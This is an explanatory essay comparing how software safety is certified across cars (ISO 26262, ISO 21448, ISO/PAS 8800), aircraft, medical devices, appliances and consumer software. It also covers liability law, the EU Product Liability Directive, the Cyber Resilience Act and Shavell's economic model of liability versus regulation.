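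The standard grades software development methods by ASIL. Suppose a piece of code applies the brakes if the radar detects an object, the camera recognises a pedestrian and the car is moving. At ASIL A, tests should execute every line of this code. From ASIL B upwards, they should also cover both outcomes, braking and not braking. At ASIL D, they should also show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. A company may use other methods if it can justify them.

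According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), developers have to trace every safety requirement through the design to its tests and use tools that automatically check code against a restricted programming style. As under IEC 61508, the highest safety level required of any software on a shared computer applies to all of it, even a convenience feature, unless the developers can show that the less critical software can't interfere with the more critical software. At ASIL C and D, this typically requires hardware that blocks one program from writing to another's memory.

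Schildbach's reasons for regulating the process this closely include the limits of redundancy as well as those of testing. Studies have found that separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so redundant programs give less protection.

The people who check this work are mostly employees of the companies involved. Project members other than the author review each document, and auditors, often from the quality department, check whether the company follows its own processes. A safety assessor then judges whether the product has achieved functional safety. ISO 26262 requires more independence from the assessor at higher ASILs. It requires no assessment at ASIL A and recommends one by someone other than the people who did the work at ASIL B. At ASIL C, the assessor must come from a different team with a different direct superior. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent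 of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

An assessor from another department of the same company can meet even the ASIL D requirement for independence. The hazard analysis needs a review at the highest degree of independence whatever the ASIL, which makes sense because an error there would lower every later requirement. According to ZVEI, no qualification scheme for assessors exists, carmakers don't expect assessment companies to hold accreditation, and the industry relies on experience and reputation.

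### How a system without faults can kill

A car can meet all of these requirements and still hit a pedestrian it should have detected. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre. No current perception system can meet it every time, and intensive testing will always find combinations of clothing, light and background in which the system fails. ISO 26262 requires developers to correct every error they find, but these failures may not come from a broken part or a faulty line of code that developers could fix.

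SMIRK's specification, for example, requires the camera software to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. A car travels about that far in four seconds at the system's top speed of 70 km/h. But a system that misses up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres still meets the specification.

One missed image need not matter, since the camera supplies at least ten a second. The chance of missing five images in a row would be less than two in a million (0.07⁵) if misses were independent, but they tend to come together because a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same in the next image. Borg and colleagues therefore also require that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the software miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

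SMIRK's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Someone lying on the road is outside the specification. Even for these limited conditions, the safety case required 34 kinds of evidence and a 185-gigabyte data set.

### ISO 21448 and the unknown scenario

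ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by performance limits and foreseeable misuse. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to find unknown ones before customers do.

Under SOTIF, developers start with the specification and ask how the intended function could cause harm. If the consequences are not acceptable, they look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that expose a weakness. A camera, for example, might miss a pedestrian who is half hidden by a parked van or standing against a low sun. The developers then improve the sensor or the software, or restrict where the function works. They verify the function by testing it in known scenarios. To validate it, they look for unknown scenarios, through road driving and simulation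 for example, and estimate how often the car would still behave dangerously. If the estimate is too high, they change the function and repeat the process.

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of ASILs. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the system places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, this hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and means QM. ISO 21448, however, requires further assessment of any hazard with both severity and controllability above zero, so the developers have to estimate the remaining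 risk and compare it with a limit.

That limit is hard to set. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", and Van Eikema Hommes recommended a more precise definition. ISO 21448 lets developers choose among several principles, such as reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable or achieving a positive risk balance, which requires the automated function to cause less harm than human drivers do.

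Developers use the chosen principle to derive validation targets, which are measurable limits for particular scenarios. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Werling and colleagues complain that, for Level 3 and above, the standard is vague about how to turn a limit for the whole car into limits for its components.

One of their examples shows that an ASIL can be a poor guide to the performance a system needs. A stationary vehicle sticks out partly into the lane, and the car ahead steers around it. In simplified numbers, a Level 3 car meets this situation once every 50 hours and will crash if it does not react, and one crash in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore have one fatal crash every 500 hours. If the developers accept one fatal crash per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in only one of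 every two million encounters. ISO 26262 rates the same event S3, E2 and C3, which gives only ASIL B.

### Thirty million hours

The obvious way to prove such a low rate is to drive and count. Suppose that dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is then:

P(no events) = e^(−λN)

This probability falls to 5 percent when λN is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. If a test of N hours ends without an event, the developers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. To show a rate below one in ten million hours, they need:

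N = 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30,000,000 hours

A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete the test. If one event occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 47 million hours. Schildbach notes that, strictly, the developers could not change the system during the test, so a significant software update would restart the count.

Proving that a system is safe enough takes far less testing when a driver can step in. For the lane-keeping aid, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable, since the driver would usually correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate, and ten cars driving continuously could finish in under two weeks. The test for the driverless car would be 10,000 times as long. The explanations based on human backup and measurability are closely connected here, because removing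 the driver raises the required performance beyond what road tests can show.

BMW's method avoids much of the driving by testing the parts separately. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the uncertainty in such small counts, the estimated probabilities of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

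The saving depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If 2 percent of an average sensor's misses affected all three sensors, in line with the machine builders' convention for common causes, the failure probability would be nearly five times as high. A thousand encounters would be too few to detect such a rare shared weakness. The full BMW method therefore analyses dependence between the sensors separately and uses simulation to combine the results. However, Borg and colleagues found that training on simulated images particularly limited the validity of their examples without pedestrians, the ones that matter for ghost braking.

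Werling and colleagues say that limiting what a system does and when it operates usually reduces risk more than any other measure, including testing. In their examples, developers drop automatic lane changes when the required failure rate looks unattainable, and the traffic-jam system does not operate in rain or roadworks. Machine builders similarly reduce risk by fencing off the machine.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

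The software that recognises pedestrians is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. According to Delseny and colleagues, data mainly determines how such a component behaves, not instructions as in conventional software. Reviewers who read the code line by line therefore learn little about whether the network will recognise someone in a wheelchair.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers first write safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to requirements for the data. If the network must recognise wheelchair users at night, the data set must contain enough examples of them at night, and the developers must show that it does. They also check the data for gaps and errors, test the model alone and in the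 car, and monitor it after release. Any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation.

For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements such as 99 percent accuracy in deciding whether the car is on a suitable road, with at most one wrong decision in ten hours. If the system's confidence drops below 0.80, it must alert the driver and begin slowing the car within 100 milliseconds. They present these figures as a proof of concept. An error rate of one in ten hours is easy to test, but it is tolerable only because a driver and other safeguards back up the system.

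Not every learned component needs all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

The specification has important gaps. According to Werling and colleagues, it lists the same methods for every integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. It also assumes that developers have already worked out how well the component must perform, which is the hardest part for Level 3. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. One concern is latency, since a slow model could delay a steering command. Another is whether the model acts in line with human values, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections.

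### Who checks the car

No American or European law requires a carmaker to follow ISO 26262. American makers certify their own cars to federal standards that set minimum performance in repeatable tests. One standard, adopted in 2024, covers emergency braking and includes track tests with pedestrian dummies. A test in which a car brakes for a dummy in set conditions can't establish how often the car will miss a real pedestrian or how carefully the maker developed the software.

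NHTSA (2020) thought a federal standard for the driving competence of automated vehicles might be premature. Such a standard needs an objective measure and a threshold, and choosing the wrong measure could give a false sense of security. The agency planned to use its powers over defects if early deployments proved unreasonably dangerous. It discussed ISO 26262 and SOTIF as possible "process measures" and asked for comments on whether they should become guidance or regulation. For the time being, without an agreed measure, checking was left until after sale. Engineers writing for the Association for Advancing Automation note that makers usually keep the safety case in their own files, though it has to withstand legal and regulatory scrutiny.

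In Europe, a carmaker applies to a national approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, often a private testing company, tests the vehicle and its systems against EU and UN regulations and reports to the authority. If the authority grants approval, the carmaker can sell that type throughout the EU and issues a certificate of conformity with each car. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building cars that match the approved type.

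Some UN regulations, including those on brakes and steering, require manufacturers to explain the safety concept of complex electronics to the technical service, and the newer UN rules on automated driving require more. European authorities therefore see some evidence of functional safety before a car is sold, but ZVEI confirms that ISO 26262 itself is not a condition of approval.

Buyers enforce the standard more directly. According to ZVEI, most contracts with suppliers of car electronics explicitly require compliance with ISO 26262, so ignoring the standard usually breaches the contract. The carmaker is also likely to examine the supplier's safety work closely. A brake controller manufacturer may therefore face a stricter check from its customer than from any government.

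Product liability gives carmakers a reason to insist on ISO 26262. In the EU, they can be liable for a defective product even if they were not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the maker can prove that nobody could have detected the defect with the technology of the time. Schildbach reports that experts largely equate that standard with ISO 26262. In the United States, only some states allow this defence, but evidence that the maker followed or exceeded the industry's best practice strongly supports its case.

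ZVEI concludes that companies must treat compliance as necessary until a judge decides otherwise, and that compliance may still not be enough. This fits the explanation based on liability, although the legal threat is rather uncertain. In 2018, companies were doing years of safety work partly because of how a court might rule, even though Schildbach knew of few or no court cases involving ISO 26262 and expected most disputes to end in settlements.

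## How the demands compare, from aircraft to consumer software

A carmaker that ignores ISO 26262 breaks no law, though it may lose contracts and lawsuits. An aircraft maker must get a public authority to accept its evidence before the design can carry paying passengers. The publisher of a photo editor has traditionally not had to prove anything about safety. The table describes the usual arrangements in Europe and the United States.

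| | Aircraft | Medical devices | Machines | Cars | Household appliances | Consumer software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the maker show? | Catastrophic failures rarer than about one per billion flight hours; software at level A to E | Benefits that outweigh the risks; software in class A to C | A performance level from a to e for each safety function | Compliance with legal standards; ASIL A to D by custom and contract | Electrical, heat and mechanical safety; software class A to C where safety relies on it | Usually nothing about injury; in the EU, security from December 2027 |
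| Who checks? | Aviation authority, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or an EU notified body; the maker alone for the lowest-risk devices | Usually the maker; a notified body for a few types | EU: approval authority. US: the maker | The maker, often with a laboratory that retailers ask for | Usually the maker |
| When? | During design, before service and after major changes | Before sale, with surveillance afterwards | Before sale | EU: before sale, then spot checks. US: authorities mainly after sale | Before sale; authorities make spot checks afterwards | Outsiders usually look only after release, if at all |
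| What if proof is missing or the product fails? | No certificate, or grounding | No sale, or a recall | Ban on sale; liability for injuries | EU: no approval. Both: recall and liability | Recall; liability for injuries | A patch; the licence limits compensation, but new EU rules override it for injuries |

The number of people one failure can kill, and whether anyone can catch that failure, seem to affect certification rigor more than the yearly death toll does. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide and airline accidents usually kill a few hundred at most, yet aircraft makers face closer outside review than carmakers. The comparison is loose because drivers cause most road deaths and faulty electronics cause very few.

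### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation engineers start from failure conditions, the effects of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. They grade each condition by its worst effect. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the five grades and the software level each requires under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that American and European authorities accept.

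| Severity | Worst effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths or loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Aircraft or crew less able to cope with adverse conditions | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
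| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

European guidance for large aircraft explains where the one in a billion comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

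1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours allows each of the 100 assumed failure conditions to occur about once in 20 years in a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. The limit comes from the accident record of older aircraft and the choice of 100 as a convenient round number of conditions.

Besides having a low failure rate, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a presentation by engineers at Renault and the aircraft supplier Safran, lists among the aircraft requirements a minimum number of independent faults for each category of consequences.

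Nobody can test software long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours. By the rule used for driverless cars, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. DO-178C instead sets objectives for the developers' work, for example that the code meets its requirements or that someone other than its author has verified it. The tests of the code become stricter from level C to level A, in the same three steps that ISO 26262 uses between ASIL A and ASIL D.

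The number of objectives is a poor measure of effort. Level C has only seven fewer objectives than level B, but Quéré and Baufreton rank A and B about equal in effort, C far below them, and D far below C.

The authority examines plans and results while the work is under way. It delegates part of this review to the manufacturer's employees, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

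### Medical devices and appliances

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, also grades software by the harm its failure could cause. Under a 2015 amendment, class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B could contribute to a minor injury, and class C could contribute to a serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documentation and checking. Class B adds a documented architecture, for example, and class C adds a detailed design of each unit.

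The medical device software standard sets no failure rate for software. Developers must assume that the software will fail, because engineers have no agreed way to estimate the probability. This counts against the idea that rigor depends on measurability. Medical device makers can't measure how often their software fails any better than carmakers can, and their industry responded by grading software only on how severe the harm from a failure could be.

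Suppose a motorised X-ray arm must stop before it presses on a patient. If only software stops it, the software is in class C. If a separate mechanical clutch limits the force to a harmless level, the class can drop, because the standard takes account of protection outside the software.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine without such protection, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors. The Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks, so the error blew fuses but injured nobody.

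A separate classification of the whole device determines who checks it. In the EU, a notified body must generally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, the makers of most moderate-risk devices must convince the FDA that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Showing equivalence is very different from demonstrating a failure rate, and the assurance it provides depends a good deal on how safe the older device was.

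IEC 60730, a standard for automatic controls, also sorts the software in household appliances into classes. Safety does not rely on class A software. Class B software prevents unsafe operation, such as overheating, and class C prevents special hazards, such as an explosion in a gas burner. People who move between industries can misread the letters, because A is the most demanding level for aircraft but the least demanding for cars, medical devices and appliances.

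### What the French cross-industry group found

A working group of Embedded France, an industry association, spent years comparing standards of this kind across aviation, cars, railways, nuclear power, space and industrial processes. Its members included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran, Alstom and France's nuclear safety institute. The comparison did not cover medical devices or household appliances.

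In 2012 the group presented two papers. *Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains*, by Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, covers how standards sort hazards. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, by Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, inventories the requirements in six software standards, including DO-178, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. It examines what each standard requires at its lowest and highest levels and what changes in between, and proposes some tentative equivalence classes.

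The industries take very similar approaches. According to Quéré and Baufreton, every industry assigns a level based at least on the worst consequences of a failure, and that level governs both the design and the development process. At the highest levels, all of them add fault tolerance to cope with remaining design errors. They all require tests to cover more of the program's structure as the level rises, and they require independent verification at the top.

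Aviation and the car industry differ mostly in what a higher safety level changes. In aviation, a higher level adds objectives that developers have to show they met, but they remain fairly free to choose their methods. In the car industry, developers produce the same documents for review from ASIL A to ASIL D, but the recommended methods become stricter, so they have to show that they used stronger techniques.

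A carmaker can give each safety requirement its own Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), whereas the other industries normally assign one level to all the software on a computer. The aviation and car standards explain how independent backups can reduce the level each part needs, but the railway and space standards give no specific guidance on this.

The industries also differ on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program. The railway standard highly recommends them at its top level, but the aviation standard doesn't recommend them even at level A. Professional habit may explain some of this difference, but the severity of accidents can't, since a train or airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

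The group knew these standards unusually well. *Joint use of static and dynamic software verification techniques*, a later paper from the same group, describes its authors as members of the committees that revise them, which also means that people who write the standards were judging their own work. They compared requirements and practical experience, but had no accident data to show which standard produces safer software.

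Quéré and Baufreton concluded that companies could share tools across industries, but they didn't expect large-scale reuse of whole products. They thought it was feasible to compare the top levels for cars, railways, nuclear power and industrial automation qualitatively. They left open whether anyone could quantify the equivalence or compare those levels with aviation's level A.

### Why the levels don't convert

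PL e permits fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, ASIL D fewer than one per hundred million, and the catastrophic category in aviation about one per billion. These limits don't form a single scale of strictness, even though each is a tenth of the one before it.

The rates are hard to compare, partly because they measure different events. The figures for machines and cars cover random hardware failures that defeat one safety function or safety goal. The aviation figure covers a failure condition of the whole aircraft, which may occur only if several systems fail together.

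The car and machine levels also take account of what happens after the failure. Suppose that the failure of a car function can kill someone only if it happens in a situation that takes up a tenth of driving time, and that nine drivers in ten would prevent the harm. ISO 26262 rates this S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B and a recommended limit of one failure per ten million hours. The rate of fatal crashes at that limit is:

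failure rate × exposure × share of drivers who can't prevent the harm

= 0.0000001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000000001 per hour

That is one fatal crash per billion hours of driving, the same as aviation's limit for a catastrophe, although the permitted failure rate for the car is a hundred times as high. The crash may kill one or two people, while the aircraft may carry 300. Aviation has no separate rating for controllability. Engineers instead consider how well the crew could cope when they judge a failure's severity.

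Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, argue that all these industries use the same basic scheme, in which each severity has a maximum acceptable probability. Levels that emphasise severity can then be equivalent to levels that emphasise probability, "provided the acceptability frontier is well defined". That condition is demanding, because the frontiers don't always use the same severity categories. ISO 13849 puts a lost finger and a death in the same class, while aviation separates a few deaths from many.

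Software is the hardest part to convert because its level describes its development process. *Arguing Conformance* (Graydon, Habli and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an aircraft maker that wants to reuse an operating system for cars. The aircraft maker needs confidence that the properties that made the system safe enough for cars also make it safe enough for aircraft. An ASIL D certificate doesn't establish this, because the carmaker may have relied on shutting the system down and letting the driver take over. *Model-based specification of safety compliance needs for critical systems* (De la Vara, Ruiz and Attwood, 2016) likewise finds that the demands of different standards usually don't match perfectly.

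### Consumer software and its licences

Consumer software has no integrity level, and most of it needs no approval before release. The exceptions depend largely on the purpose the maker states. In 2018, the FDA authorised an Apple Watch app that records the heart's electrical activity and looks for an irregular rhythm, but the step counter on the same watch needed no authorisation.

Customers can't easily use the courts to demand proof either. Software licences commonly disclaim warranties, the promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to a sale. The MIT licence, widely used for open-source software, provides the program "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any damages. Commercial licences often cap compensation at the price the customer paid and exclude consequential losses, such as lost profits.

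American sales law, which courts have often applied to software, allows much of this. But if consumer goods injure someone, a clause that excludes consequential damages for the injury is presumptively unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. No such presumption applies to commercial losses.

The Washington Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* shows how strongly licence clauses can limit a software vendor's liability. A building contractor used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for a hospital project, and a bug made the bid about 1.95 million dollars too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. The court still enforced the licence, which limited the contractor's compensation to the licence fee.

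The economic-loss rule usually prevents a customer in this position from suing for negligence, a claim that doesn't depend on the contract. Under the rule, a buyer whose only loss is financial generally can't recover in tort, the area of law that covers negligence and defective products. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court applied the rule even to damage that a product does to itself. The court reasoned that commercial parties can allocate such risks through warranties and prices.

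For software, the rule limits customers to the remedies in their licence, which often provides almost none. States recognise exceptions, such as fraud or a duty that exists independently of the contract. But the rule still spares software makers much of the pressure that makes carmakers collect evidence for a future trial, which supports the explanation based on liability.

### Is software unregulated because it is harmless?

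Lighter demands are reasonable for most consumer software because its failures rarely hurt anyone. When a photo editor crashes, the user loses an hour's work. Requiring aircraft-style evidence for such programs would waste a great deal of money, and most free ones would probably disappear.

It works less well for software as a whole. Snapchat, a messaging app, once had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, hit a tree shortly after one of them opened the filter. Parents of two of the men argued that the feature encouraged dangerous driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let their negligent design claim proceed, without deciding whether the app caused the crash.

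General-purpose software can also do harm because hospitals and emergency services depend on it. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34 percent of health service trusts in England and estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the organisations that hadn't installed it share the responsibility.

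In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures, and some American emergency call lines stopped working. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for losses it estimated at more than 500 million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia court allowed Delta to proceed with claims including gross negligence.

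The worst example is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on its figures. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Horizon was a custom system, not a consumer product, but it was bookkeeping software, which generally isn't treated as safety-critical.

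These cases show that harmlessness can't fully explain why some software is lightly regulated. A toaster faces stricter safety rules than Horizon did, though no toaster model has done comparable harm. In each case the harm was indirect, arising through a driver's choice, a hospital's dependence or a prosecutor's trust in a printout. Existing safety rules mostly cover products that burn, crush or shock people directly. When a person makes a decision between the software's error and the injury, regulators tend to treat that person as the safeguard. The prosecutors and judges in the Horizon cases did not catch the errors because they trusted the software's output.

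### What the new EU liability law changes

The EU has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985, but it was long unclear whether they applied to software. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles this by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability still doesn't depend on fault, but compensation now covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. Contracts can't exclude this liability. American courts are still working out how far software counts as a product, an issue that recent lawsuits over chatbots also raise.

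The directive makes claims easier to prove. According to *The Product Liability Directive*, an overview by the law firm Linklaters, the directive introduces presumptions about defects and causes, and rights to obtain evidence. A court may, for example, presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A faulty update or a missing security update can also create liability while the manufacturer still controls the software, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian developer's account of the law.

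The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for an injury the agent causes, but not for money it loses. The directive would therefore not help the contractor in the *Mortenson* case. Private individuals can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but businesses can't claim for data they use professionally.

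The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction to the original text brought that date forward by one day. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with less than four months left, counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky noted on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

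A delay matters because a directive generally doesn't create duties between private parties until a country writes it into national law. Someone injured by an app in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping its defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland continues to exclude it. A software company could therefore be liable for a bug in Finland but not for the same bug in Germany.

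### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The directive applies after someone has suffered damage. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets conditions for selling most hardware and software in the EU, but they concern security against attack. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act*, a journal article, discusses the law in the context of the market's failure to make connected devices secure, and notes that attacks can affect consumers' health and safety. In 2024, for example, hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes and shouted insults through their speakers.

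Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and, for the final report, 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability or a month for an incident.

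The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

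Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers will check their own products. When it proposed the law, the European Commission (2022) estimated that 90 percent of products, including games, word processors and smart speakers, would need only self-assessment. The other 10 percent would face stricter treatment because of their function, intended use or possible impact. The final law changed the categories, but *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a guide from the law firm CMS, still places the vast majority of products in the default group.

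Article 32, in the official text on EUR-Lex, sets out who must check the rest. Makers of "important" products in class I, such as password managers, may self-certify if they apply harmonised standards. Class II products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Makers of free and open-source software in either class may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

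If no suitable standard exists for a class I product, its maker must also have an outside body check it, so the timetable for writing standards can change who does the checking. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard under the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, but it contains only general principles, and more than 30 others are still in preparation. In July, the Commission proposed to postpone the 2026 drafting deadlines by two months, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports. The dates in the Act stayed the same. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists more standards as due on 30 October 2027, which would leave companies six weeks to apply them.

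None of this gives consumer software an integrity level. The Act leaves risks unrelated to security to other EU laws, so a navigation app that directs drivers onto a closed bridge could meet all its requirements. However, breaching the Act can affect a claim under the liability directive. A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, unless the manufacturer can rebut this. If someone harmed by a product sues, their lawyer may be the first person outside the company to read its self-assessment.

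## What theory predicts, and what cost studies and surveys find

If a company expects to pay for every injury its product causes, it already has a reason to make the product safe, and inspecting the product before sale may add little. To that extent, lawsuits and safety rules are substitutes. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis, Shavell (1983) names four factors that should decide between them: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

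### When lawsuits are enough

Steven Shavell put most of this into a mathematical model in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the company minimises:

x + p(x) × h

A company that fears only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

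x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victims sue, and y is what the company owns, since it can't pay more than that.

Suppose a better sensor costs 1 million euros and cuts the chance of a 200-million-euro accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average it prevents 2 million euros of harm, so it is worth buying. A company that expects to be sued and can pay in full will buy it. A company with assets of 50 million can't lose more than that, so it would save only 0.5 million on average and won't buy the sensor. A rich company whose victims sue in only four cases out of ten won't buy it either, because it would save only 0.8 million.

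A safety rule works even on companies that are poor or hard to sue. But in the model, the authority can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Companies with small risks then spend too much on safety, and companies with large risks spend too little. Rules therefore work best where companies' risks are similar. In an extension of the model, the authority knows something the companies don't, such as how severe accidents tend to be. If companies underestimate the danger, lawsuits give them too little incentive to take care, even when they can pay.

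Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The authority can then set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, because liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. The American system for cars looks rather like this, with modest federal standards and a serious threat of lawsuits.

The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of company. The entries are rough judgements for illustration.

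| | Press maker | Carmaker | App maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk better? | The maker knows the press, but authorities know the common injuries from long experience | The maker, by a wide margin where software is involved | The maker knows the code; perhaps nobody knows all the uses |
| Could it pay? | Usually, with insurance, since most accidents injure one worker | Usually, though a defect across a whole fleet could strain it | A large company could; two people with a million users could not |
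| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Rarely, because the injury is immediate and the machine is still there | Sometimes, because a software fault can look like driver error | Often, because harm is indirect and licences limit claims |
| What would outside checks cost? | A lot per machine, since many designs sell in small numbers | Little per car, since one approval covers a long production run | A lot per app, since there are so many and they change so often |
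| What do the conditions favour? | Mainly liability, with rules for well-known hazards | Liability and rules together | Rules for the riskiest apps, since lawsuits are weak |

The press maker fits the theory well. Most machine builders in Europe certify their own work, but the law treats certain presses more strictly. The United States is more complicated because workers' compensation laws usually stop an injured worker from suing the employer but not the manufacturer. The company that built a guard therefore faces more liability than the employer that may have removed it, which is a reason to inspect workplaces as well as machines.

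The prediction of joint use is correct for carmakers, but it is too vague to explain why Europe requires approval before sale and America does not, even though the same companies sell similar cars in both. American victims may sue more readily, which would let the government ask for less in advance. This explanation is plausible, but strong litigation could have either made approval unnecessary or grown because there was no approval.

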